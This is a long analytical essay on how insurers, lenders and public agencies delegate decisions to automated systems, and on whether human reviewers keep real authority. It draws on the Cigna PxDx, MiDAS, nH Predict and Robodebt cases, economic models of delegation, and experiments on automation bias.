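A sceptic could argue that "drift" is a flattering name for decisions that managers made but don't want to take responsibility for. Both documented cases give this view considerable support. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that his team had sent the idea for PxDx to the legal department, which approved it. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the list after a company presentation estimated that doing so would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that Cigna had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million. The presentation also warned of "a negative customer experience".

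Michigan's agency likewise set out to automate as much of the claims process as possible, according to the appeals court. Its consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had advised that MiDAS should only recommend a decision for an examiner to review. Even then, the examiner would have been under pressure to agree, because disagreeing with the system would have required a manager's approval. CSG also suggested that the questionnaire should not imply to claimants that answering was voluntary. The agency instead let the software make findings alone, and the form it adopted did not warn claimants that not answering would lead to a finding of fraud.

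These cases may still be a poor guide to how authority usually moves, because deliberate choices are more likely to come to light. The cases became known through leaked documents and lawsuits, and a deliberate plan leaves presentations and legal opinions for reporters and lawyers to find. When an analyst changes a cut-off, the only trace may be a line in a configuration log. A single system can also involve both choice and accident. Michigan's agency controlled the logic trees, but it said it discovered only later that some of the wages it had counted were not from the weeks people had claimed for.

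The best evidence that someone chose to hand a decision to a system is a written prediction, made before the change, of whose outcomes the change would alter. Cigna's 2014 presentation is about as clear as such evidence gets. If no one chose the transfer, an investigator would expect to find a change request that covers only speed, file formats or backlog, approved by someone who was not responsible for the decisions.

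System logs help answer the separate question of who decided a case. In MiDAS, the word "batch" beside a stage meant that the software had changed the case's status automatically. An examiner had opened the three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, but "batch" appeared beside the steps that decided them. Those steps took seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless gave the opinion that an examiner had made the findings. *The Authority Resolution Framework* proposes measuring the gap between an organisation's decision logs and its documented authority, but does not test the method. Even a reliable measure would not answer the sceptic's objection, because accident and concealment can produce the same gap.

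Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A manager who sees such figures and leaves the arrangement in place has chosen to keep it, even if the original setting was an accident.

The direction of the changes is another clue to whether they were accidental, because accidents should sometimes cost the institution money. If ten unapproved changes were each equally likely to save or cost it money, the probability that all ten would save it money by chance would be 1 in 1,024. But managers notice losses and reverse the changes that caused them, while changes that save money attract fewer complaints, particularly where staff have savings targets. The surviving settings can then all favour the institution without anyone having planned it. An investigator would therefore need to include the changes that managers reversed, and compare how quickly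 the institution corrected errors that cost it money with how quickly it corrected errors that cost its customers money.

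## Why do institutions choose to hand decisions over?

The most obvious reason is the cost of people's time. The hypothetical lender's underwriters spend about 17 minutes on each referral. If an hour of their work costs £40, each review costs about £11, and letting the system decide 8,500 applications a month without them saves about £96,000. If each bad loan costs the lender £5,000, the arrangement saves money unless the system approves at least 20 more bad loans a month than the underwriters would have. Wrongful declines have little effect on the calculation, because the lender loses only the profit it would have made on those loans.

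Automation saves more when an institution makes more decisions, and institutions partly choose how many they make. In the United States, private Medicare Advantage plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. These plans made nearly 50 million decisions in 2023 on whether to authorise care in advance, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. Traditional Medicare, which requires authorisation for far fewer services, made fewer than 400,000. An insurer that requires more authorisations creates much of the work that software then helps it handle.

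Speed matters most in payments, where a customer is waiting at the till and no analyst could review the transaction in time. Fraud losses add to the pressure to automate. A Visa executive told CNBC in July 2024 that the company had prevented $40 billion of fraud in a year, though that is Visa's own estimate and does not show how much an older system would have caught. In lending, an applicant with an instant offer from one bank has little reason to wait three days for another's, so a slow lender may lose its best applicants first. Competitors also copy each other. Ross and Herman, reporting for the health news site STAT, found that Elevance, Cigna and CVS Health had, like UnitedHealth, bought the capability to predict patients' care needs.

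Managers also like software because a fixed model gives the same answer each time it assesses the same file, whereas two underwriters may disagree. Athey and colleagues add that effort is no burden to an AI once it is built, and that its owner can programme it not to be risk-averse. But the owner must first put the institution's objectives into digital form, and the system will repeat any mistake in them across every case.

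Banks publish much more about how many people use their AI tools than about what an automated decision saves. Sisodia reports that JPMorganChase had 200,000 users on its internal language-model platform within eight months, and that Bank of America said an AI assistant for employees had greatly reduced calls to its IT help desk. He treats such disclosures as evidence of what the banks deployed, not as independent evidence of productivity. Neither figure shows what a credit decision cost before and after automation.

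### Reasons to hold back

An underwriter's bad judgement affects only the files she handles, but a faulty rule affects everyone it applies to. Their shared grievance makes it easier to bring a class action or write a newspaper story. The institution can also cite human review when a customer complains, which is a reason to keep a reviewer even if she changes few outcomes.

Loss of expertise takes longer to show. Sisodia argues that AI can weaken apprenticeship if it improves what junior staff produce faster than it improves what they can do unaided. At the hypothetical lender, a new underwriter sees only the 1,500 applications that the model flagged as doubtful. She may never learn what an ordinary good application looks like, yet the lender will rely on her if the model fails. This loss does not appear in this year's cost per case, so a manager with an annual savings target has little reason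 to consider it.

### Why taking authority away weakens effort

Giving a system the final say can also make staff less careful in the cases that still need them. Athey and colleagues built their model around this problem. In the model, a principal, a human agent and an AI must choose among several "projects". In lending, these could be a lender, a loan officer and a credit system choosing among different loan sizes and terms for a difficult applicant.

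The payoffs follow Aghion and Tirole's model. The lender gets B from its own favourite project and αB from the officer's favourite. The officer gets b from her own favourite and βb from the lender's. Both α and β are at most 1. Doing nothing is worth zero to the lender and the officer.

The officer must work to learn what the projects are worth, perhaps by reading bank statements or calling an employer. She succeeds with probability e, and each increase in e is harder for her than the last. The AI succeeds with probability E at no extra cost, and then identifies the lender's favourite project. The lender first decides who gets the final say. The officer, knowing this, decides how hard to work. Whoever lacks the final say then reports what they found, and the other chooses.

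If the AI has the final say, it takes the superior's place in Aghion and Tirole's formula, and the lender expects to gain EB + (1 − E)eαB. If the officer has the final say, the lender expects

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

She now acts on whatever she learns and falls back on the AI when she learns nothing. An increase in her chance of success is worth (1 − βE)b to her when she decides, but only (1 − E)b when the AI does. She therefore works at least as hard with authority as without it. Athey and colleagues warn that taking authority away risks people "falling asleep at the wheel".

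The table below gives an example with B = 100, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and b = 0.8. Effort e reduces the officer's payoff by e²/2, a form the paper also uses, so her chance of success equals the value she puts on raising it.

| AI's chance of success | Officer's chance if she decides | Lender's gain if she decides | Officer's chance if the AI decides | Lender's gain if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
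| No AI | 80% | 72.0 | – | – |
| 25% | 70% | 70.5 | 60% | 65.5 |
| 50% | 60% | 74.0 | 40% | 68.0 |
| 75% | 50% | 82.5 | 20% | 79.5 |
| 90% | 44% | 90.0 | 8% | 90.7 |

An AI with a 75 per cent chance of success finds an answer more often than the officer does, and its answer suits the lender better. The lender still gains more by leaving the officer in charge, because she then investigates enough to cover many of the AI's failures. In this example, the lender should hand the decision to the AI only when the AI's chance of success exceeds 87.5 per cent.

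A weak AI can leave a lender worse off than having none. With a success rate of 25 per cent, it discourages more human work than it replaces, whether the person or the AI has the final say. If the AI decides, it needs a success rate of about 61 per cent before the lender benefits. An institution may therefore keep a system less reliable than engineers could make it, which Athey and colleagues call "unreliable AI".

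The case for a biased AI also depends on the officer's effort. Suppose she has the final say and the AI has a 50 per cent chance of success. The AI then switches from recommending the lender's favourite project to recommending one worth 90 to the lender and nothing to her. She has more to lose by not doing her own research, so she does more of it. Her chance of success rises from 60 to 80 per cent, and the lender's gain rises from 74 to 81. Athey and colleagues call this "antagonistic AI". It works only if the officer keeps the final say, since slanting the recommendations has no effect on her effort when the AI decides.

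Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives Athey's example of managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. An unbiased AI could antagonise them into reading every application to make a case for their favourites. Letting the AI overrule them would stop that, but would also give them less reason to look for good candidates. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not estimate how much real employees' effort depends on their authority. If it barely does, better AI is simply better for the principal.

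### Delegating when a person would decide better

Delegation can also be rational when everyone agrees that a person would improve the decision. In *Exploring the impact of artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treat recent AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. They define judgement as working out what the possible outcomes are worth when nobody can write that down as code. They show that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would produce a better result.

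Limited staff time alone could explain why a lender hands over decisions that people would make better. Suppose an underwriter's review costs £11 and improves the expected result of a large mortgage by £300 and that of a £1,000 personal loan by £5. The lender will review the mortgage and leave the personal loan to the system.

Agrawal and colleagues also find that better prediction allows riskier decisions and may make outcomes more variable. Delegating loan decisions to an AI system could therefore lead a lender to approve people it once turned away.

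### When customers and supervisors bear the consequences

Both models leave out people who matter in a regulated firm, such as loan applicants. In Athey and colleagues' model, doing nothing is worth zero to both the principal and the agent. But in lending, doing nothing usually means declining the application, and an applicant who needed the money to repair a car may lose their job as a result.

The bottom row of the table shows how far the interests of the lender and its applicants can diverge. When the AI has a 90 per cent chance of success, giving it the final say earns the lender 0.7 more than giving it to the officer. But the share of applications that neither of them works out rises from 5.6 to 9.2 per cent, because the officer has almost stopped looking. As a result, another 36 of every 1,000 applicants get nothing because nobody established what they should get. If the lender had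 to pay more than 20 for each of them, a fifth of what its best project is worth, it would do better to leave the officer in charge. A supervisor could impose such a cost through fines or compensation, or could require human review.

Deliberately unreliable or biased systems look much less attractive when regulators supervise the institution using them. A lender that kept its model inaccurate to keep staff alert would have to explain to wrongly declined applicants why it had chosen to make avoidable errors. If the model's bias disadvantaged a group protected by discrimination law, the lender could not defend it as a way to motivate employees.

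In the main version of the theoretical model, the AI reports nothing when it fails to find the best project. A real credit model scores every file, including those it misjudges, so the officer can't simply step in when a score is missing and must work out which scores to doubt. Experiments can measure how well reviewers do this, but the theoretical model probably understates how difficult it is.

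The trade-off in Agrawal and colleagues' result also affects customers differently from lenders. A lender can accept a slightly worse decision on each small loan because the savings add up over thousands of them. The applicant gets one decision, and someone who only ever borrows small sums may never receive a human review.

### naviHealth's nH Predict

In Athey and colleagues' model, the officer works harder when she has authority because she can act on what she learns. An employer can remove that incentive without removing the authority, by penalising staff who depart from the system's output. Critics accuse naviHealth of doing this. The company manages patients' stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities for Medicare Advantage insurers, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in 2020.

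naviHealth's nH Predict software compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported that the company's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a forecast of 16.6 days, 1 per cent is about four hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, staff would have more room in individual cases, but those who extended one patient's stay would need to shorten another's to meet it.

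The lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in 2023 is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the nH Predict software replaced doctors, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, winning about 90 per cent of their appeals. The 90 per cent figure covers only those few patients, who may have had the strongest cases, so it is not the software's error rate, though people often quote it that way. Even so, such a high reversal rate suggests that many of the challenged denials should not have happened.

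UnitedHealth denies that its nH Predict software decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a division of labour between about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) and about 122 medical directors, who are doctors. According to the company, coordinators can approve care, but only a medical director can deny it, after an individual review that applies Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict". The company says that the software helps families and staff plan for a patient's discharge, and that controlling costs was one of Congress's aims in creating Medicare Advantage.

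UnitedHealth also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule their reviews of whether a patient still qualifies, though each coordinator is responsible for the final schedule. So even by the company's own account, the software affects how soon anyone asks whether care should end, even if a doctor decides every denial. If coordinators also face pressure to match the forecast, they have a reason to refer the patient to that doctor around the predicted date.

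In at least one case, the forecast seems to have played a more direct role. Ross and Herman obtained records in which a naviHealth medical director cited the forecast of 16.6 days in asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. The patient received a denial two days later. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealth, so the case does not establish UnitedHealth's practice.

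In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. The surviving claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the software's purpose, its expected savings and the incentives of the staff who used it, but not the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company and the software arrived together, the algorithm's effect on denials can't be separated from that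 of new staff and policies.

In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for insurance because their premiums covered a human review process they did not receive. On that theory, even a member whose claim the insurer decided correctly could have lost money, because the member paid for a doctor's judgement but received a forecast instead.

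On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. But the *Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) moved an expert deadline in September and required the parties to propose other changes. No court has yet found that nH Predict made the decisions.

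### Australia's Robodebt

A savings target can give a public agency much the same incentive that shareholders give a company. The Australian government's 2015 budget included expected savings from a scheme to recover welfare overpayments, later known as Robodebt. Staff had previously investigated mismatches between the income people reported each fortnight and the annual income in their tax records, and could ask employers for details. The new system left most of that work to recipients. If someone did not supply adequate records, the system averaged their annual income across the fortnights, which could create false debts in the same way as Michigan's wage averaging.

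Removing the investigator let the department pursue many more people at a much lower cost per case. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an independent public inquiry, found that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal to Cabinet said that no new legislation was necessary. Ministers therefore made an explicit choice to automate, but they did not receive a fair account of its legality.

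The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission put the scheme's savings at about A$406 million and its costs at about A$971 million. Some of those costs came from stopping the scheme and repaying people, and no estimate of the cost per review would have included them. Recipients also suffered losses that neither figure includes.

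### Autonomous retinal screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and people with diabetes need regular eye examinations to catch it early. IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina taken in an ordinary clinic. Its output is an instruction to staff either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the screening in 12 months. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised it in April 2018 as the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

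The system's authority and its limits were therefore explicit from the beginning. It covers adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with retinopathy, and it decides on referral but not on treatment. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites before authorisation. Among patients whose images it could analyse, it detected about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. It wrongly cleared about one in eight patients with more than mild disease, which is one reason to repeat the screening a year later.

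When AI examines diabetic patients' eyes in a primary care clinic, it replaces little human work, because the clinic usually has nobody qualified to read the images. Many patients would otherwise be referred to a specialist and never attend the appointment. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered one group an immediate autonomous AI examination and referred the other to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22 per cent of the second. The trial did not measure whether the examinations saved patients' sight, but patients who miss a specialist appointment get no benefit from the specialist's better judgement.

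The system's maker also accepted liability for its errors when clinics use it as authorised, and carried malpractice insurance. This gives the company a financial reason to avoid wrongly clearing patients. Clinic staff take the photographs and pass on the result, but they do not have to answer for a diagnosis they could not check.

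## Do human reviewers keep the authority they are given on paper?

Clinics that use autonomous retinal screening have no one to check the result. Other institutions give a reviewer the formal right to reject what the system proposes. The hypothetical lender's three underwriters have that right over 1,500 referrals a month and overturn the suggested outcome in 60 of them.

That figure does not show whether the underwriters' overrides reduce errors. Suppose the model's suggestion is wrong in 75 of the 1,500 cases, and the underwriters override 60 suggestions, or 4 per cent. If 40 of those overrides correct wrong suggestions and 20 overturn right ones, the number of wrong outcomes falls to 55. If 20 correct wrong suggestions and 40 overturn right ones, it rises to 95.

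Whether reviewers notice the system's errors is a separate question from whether their overrides improve outcomes. Researchers measure how well reviewers notice errors by planting known ones in an experiment, and they usually judge overrides by following real cases until the borrower repays or defaults.

### Noticing the system's errors

Some of the clearest recent evidence of automation bias comes from doctors using language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to judge a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's unmodified advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted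 errors into the advice on three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

The average probably understates the effect of a wrong answer, because it includes three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the second scored about 28 points lower than the first on the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. But no group of doctors in the trial worked alone, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy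 significantly below an unaided baseline.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

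Doctors may copy less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the paper calls compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. That seems too strong, because if the chatbot was usually right, a doctor who copied it and a doctor who reasoned independently would write much the same notes.

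### Loan staff who ignore good advice

Experiments with loan staff have found almost the opposite problem. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 simplified versions of real applications and earned ten cents for every correct decision, meaning an approval for someone who had repaid on time or a refusal for someone who had not. The specialists saw the AI's output in different forms:

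| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and the AI's score from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right in 66 per cent of cases, and following the AI in 82 per cent. The specialists saw the score but gained little of its benefit. They were two percentage points more accurate than when working alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

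The specialists decided more accurately when they were shown less information. A specialist who distrusts the AI may see a score of 58 and refuse the loan. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50, she can't tell whether it is 58 or 95, and she is more likely to approve. Thresholds of 30 and 70 did not help because the threshold has to be close to the point at which the AI's prediction would favour approval. The display raised accuracy by bringing specialists closer to the AI's answer, so the person who designed it gained some of the authority that the specialists lost.

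The specialists in the experiment had no information that the AI lacked. They saw the loan's size and repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in employment, and three credit scores, and they could not telephone anyone. Under those conditions, any change a reviewer made to the AI's decision would be an error or a lucky guess, so it would be unfair to conclude from the experiment that loan officers are useless.

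In a larger European study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gave 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI system. These professionals also "largely ignored AI advice", according to EU Policy Lab (2024), the centre's policy-design group. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that they were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. Such reviewers keep their authority but do not use it to filter out bad advice.

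It is not obvious why doctors and loan staff differ, but the form of the advice may be part of the reason. The Pakistani doctors got written recommendations and the radiologists got a category, both of which are easy to adopt whole. Loan specialists had to interpret a score such as 58, and it was the yes-or-no version that influenced them. But doctors sometimes ignore good advice too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve the performance of 50 doctors, although the model did better alone.

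### Whether overrides improve outcomes

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese lender to small businesses that let an AI system decide every application from 2021 to mid-2023. A regulatory cap on interest rates then limited how much more the system could charge risky borrowers, and it rejected so many applicants that it held back the company's growth. The lender hired loan officers to make the final decisions. Each officer reads the system's recommendation, spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and then decides.

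These officers have real authority. The system had recommended refusing 61 per cent of the loans they approved in 2024. They lent 162,000 yuan on average where the system proposed 127,000, charged 14.5 per cent interest instead of 18.2, and gave borrowers about eight months longer to repay.

This made little difference to average profit. Across some 18,500 loans, Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan and that the system's terms would have earned 13,377. The officers did better on 52 per cent of the loans, but some of their worst decisions were very costly.

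The comparison assumes that every borrower would have accepted the system's terms and repaid the same proportion, because nobody can observe what they would have done. Some would have refused to pay 18 per cent, which makes the estimate too favourable to the AI, while others might have found a smaller loan easier to repay, which makes it too unfavourable. For loans that the system wanted to refuse, the main estimate uses the smaller, more expensive loan it proposed alongside the refusal, rather than no loan. The study covers only approvals, so it can't show how often officers turned away good customers.

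Human reviewers seem to make better decisions when they disagree with an algorithm selectively rather than freely. In an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes his field experiment on lending, reported in *The Power of Disagreement*. The lender's algorithm was already highly accurate, and evaluators usually did best to follow it. The gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators noticed that the factors behind a recommendation seemed to contradict one another. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. When evaluators could see those factors, they did not disagree much more often, but they chose better when to do so. They rejected fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more bad loans.

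Reviewers can also detect risk that a model misses. The American lending platform LendingClub randomly selects some borrowers for staff to verify, which let *Second Opinions* compare people with identical observable credit profiles. Verified borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the staff's adjustments predicted later defaults beyond what the AI had predicted. A higher rate can itself cause a default, but the paper argues that the staff had identified borrowers who were already riskier. In an earlier experiment with companies that sell goods on credit, Costello, Down and Mehta gave half the companies more discretion to depart from a machine's recommendation. According to Chen and colleagues, credit risk fell further among those companies.

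Older studies reported worse results from overrides. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's ranking hired employees who left sooner. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendation. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make more use of relevant private information and to react less to dramatic recent events.

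Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, a person and an AI together did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before the current language models. If the pattern holds, adding a reviewer will lower accuracy in more decisions as AI improves.

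### What makes a reviewer better or worse

The best reason to expect a reviewer to improve on a system's decisions is that the reviewer may have information the system lacks. At the Chinese lender, one officer noted that an applicant with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff, which the existence of the lawsuit alone would not show. Others noted that a son or daughter had offered to help with repayments. Loans with a note about family support did better, relative to the system's terms, by about 0.9 per cent of the amount lent. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in radiology, where AI predictions did not improve performance on average but contextual information did.

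However, the officers' contribution fell by between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent of the amount lent in harder cases, where the borrower already had loans elsewhere or worked in an industry the officer did not know. Lenders refer cases to people because the cases are difficult. A conversation can help when facts are missing, but an underwriter may be worse than the model at weighing many facts at once.

Fatigue during peak hours and in the half-hour before dinner also lowered the officers' contribution, but by less than 0.4 per cent of the amount lent. These officers met each applicant for 30 minutes, so the study is weak evidence about reviewers who have only seconds per case, as Cigna's medical directors allegedly did. A reviewer without time to open the file can't find information that the system didn't use.

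Making reviewers form a view before they see the system's output seems sensible, and the EDPS paper suggests auditing whether this works better. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied the order in their experiment and found no systematic effect on decisions. The result is not conclusive, because only a tenth of cases showed the AI's signal first and the specialists gave the signal too little weight regardless of order. Delaying the output should help most where reviewers would otherwise copy it, as the radiologists did.

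Reviewers respond to what their employer rewards, sometimes at the expense of good decisions. The Chinese officers' contribution fell when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. In July 2024 the lender began to judge them explicitly on defaults as well. After that, Friday deadlines and favouritism towards personal contacts did less damage, but the pressure from lagging behind colleagues did not ease, and complexity and fatigue did more harm.

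Reviewers can lose their authority to override a system when managers forbid or punish overrides. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. At naviHealth, staff allegedly risked discipline if rehabilitation stays differed too much from the forecast. The evidence in both cases is descriptive, not experimental.

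The Pakistani doctors still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training, so general training does not remove it. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the bias. Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true difference could plausibly be as low as 1.4. The three rating models only had to spot mistakes that researchers had inserted. They might help less with errors that language models make naturally, because they could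 make the same ones.

Then there is the question of how rare errors are. Let p be the share of the system's suggestions that are wrong, c the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong one, and f the chance that she overturns a right one. If there are only two possible outcomes, review reduces the number of errors only when

pc > (1 − p)f.

When half the suggestions are wrong, as they were for the doctors who received flawed advice, a reviewer reduces errors if she is more likely to overturn a wrong suggestion than a right one. At the hypothetical lender, where 5 per cent are wrong, she must be more than 19 times as likely to do so. At 1 per cent, the ratio must exceed 99. A wrongly refused mortgage may do far more harm than a wrongly approved one, and a lender that weighs errors by harm can accept a lower ratio for refusals. Even so, results from experiments with many planted errors do not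 carry over directly to a system that is nearly always right.

Reviewers also find it harder to stay attentive when errors are rare. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 résumés with help from AI of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged the résumés less accurately than those with the worse AI. Athey and colleagues' model predicts this effect.

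### The case for review and the case against it

The best argument for human review is that some cases fall outside what the system has learned. A reviewer can ask an applicant why her income stopped in March, which a model can't do, and may learn that she was recovering from surgery and has since returned to work. This argument supports review in which someone gathers new facts. It gives much less support to review in which someone looks at the same data as the model and clicks a button.

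A hearing may also be worth having when it does not change the decision, because people who lose their benefits have reason to want someone to listen to them. Studies of accuracy do not measure that value. Customers do appear to respond to human involvement. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment at a large European savings bank, some customers received investment advice from an AI alone, and others received advice on which a banker had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and customers followed it more.

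Human review might also preserve expertise. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's study, less experienced specialists did worse without AI. This fits the idea that people learn the job by doing it, though the more experienced group may also have done better because weak performers had left the industry. Any such benefit depends on what reviewers do, since an underwriter who approves suggestions all day gets little practice at assessing risks.

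Critics reply that an ineffective reviewer is worse than none, because her presence makes the system look controlled. Ben Green (2022) made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a review of 41 such policies. He argued that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, so the policies give false reassurance, let agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and shift blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it. *Crediting Humans* (2025), a study of consumer lending, similarly notes that organisations put people in the loop partly to assign accountability and liability. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

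The savings-bank experiment can support either side of the debate. Customers' extra trust is well placed if a banker's final say protects them from bad advice. But if her involvement doesn't improve the advice, they are following it more readily for a reason unrelated to its quality. An insurer could similarly make people more willing to accept a denial by adding a doctor's signature.

Green's argument seems right about review that only involves approving an output on a screen, but much weaker when applied to the 30-minute meeting. His remedy also sensibly puts the burden of proof on institutions. They cite human review as a safeguard, so they should be able to show that it catches errors.

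### What the EDPS recommends

The EDPS paper challenges 12 assumptions about human oversight. Two of these, both about technology, are that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand over to a person when something unusual happens. The second is a common belief about referrals, but a model can refer a case only if someone has programmed it to detect that kind of uncertainty. It may also give a wrong result with high confidence for an applicant unlike any in its data.

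Seven assumptions concern how people and systems work together: that automation does not influence judgement; that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it; that reviewers have the authority to decide; that combining people and machines works better; that reviewers have adequate means to override; that explanations improve oversight; and that oversight can make up for a poor system. The other three are that reviewers know what to do, can do it, and intend to protect the people affected. On intentions, the EDPS cites Australia's Robodebt, where staff processed debt notices without proper review under targets that rewarded volume. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

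The evidence on explanations is more divided than the list suggests. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations about antidepressants did more damage when they came with simple, limited explanations. Lu's lending experiment found that seeing the model's reasons made overrides more accurate. Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, found that evaluators did best with both extensive information and machine-generated explanations. An explanation probably helps when the reviewer has enough facts to test it against, and otherwise mainly reassures her.

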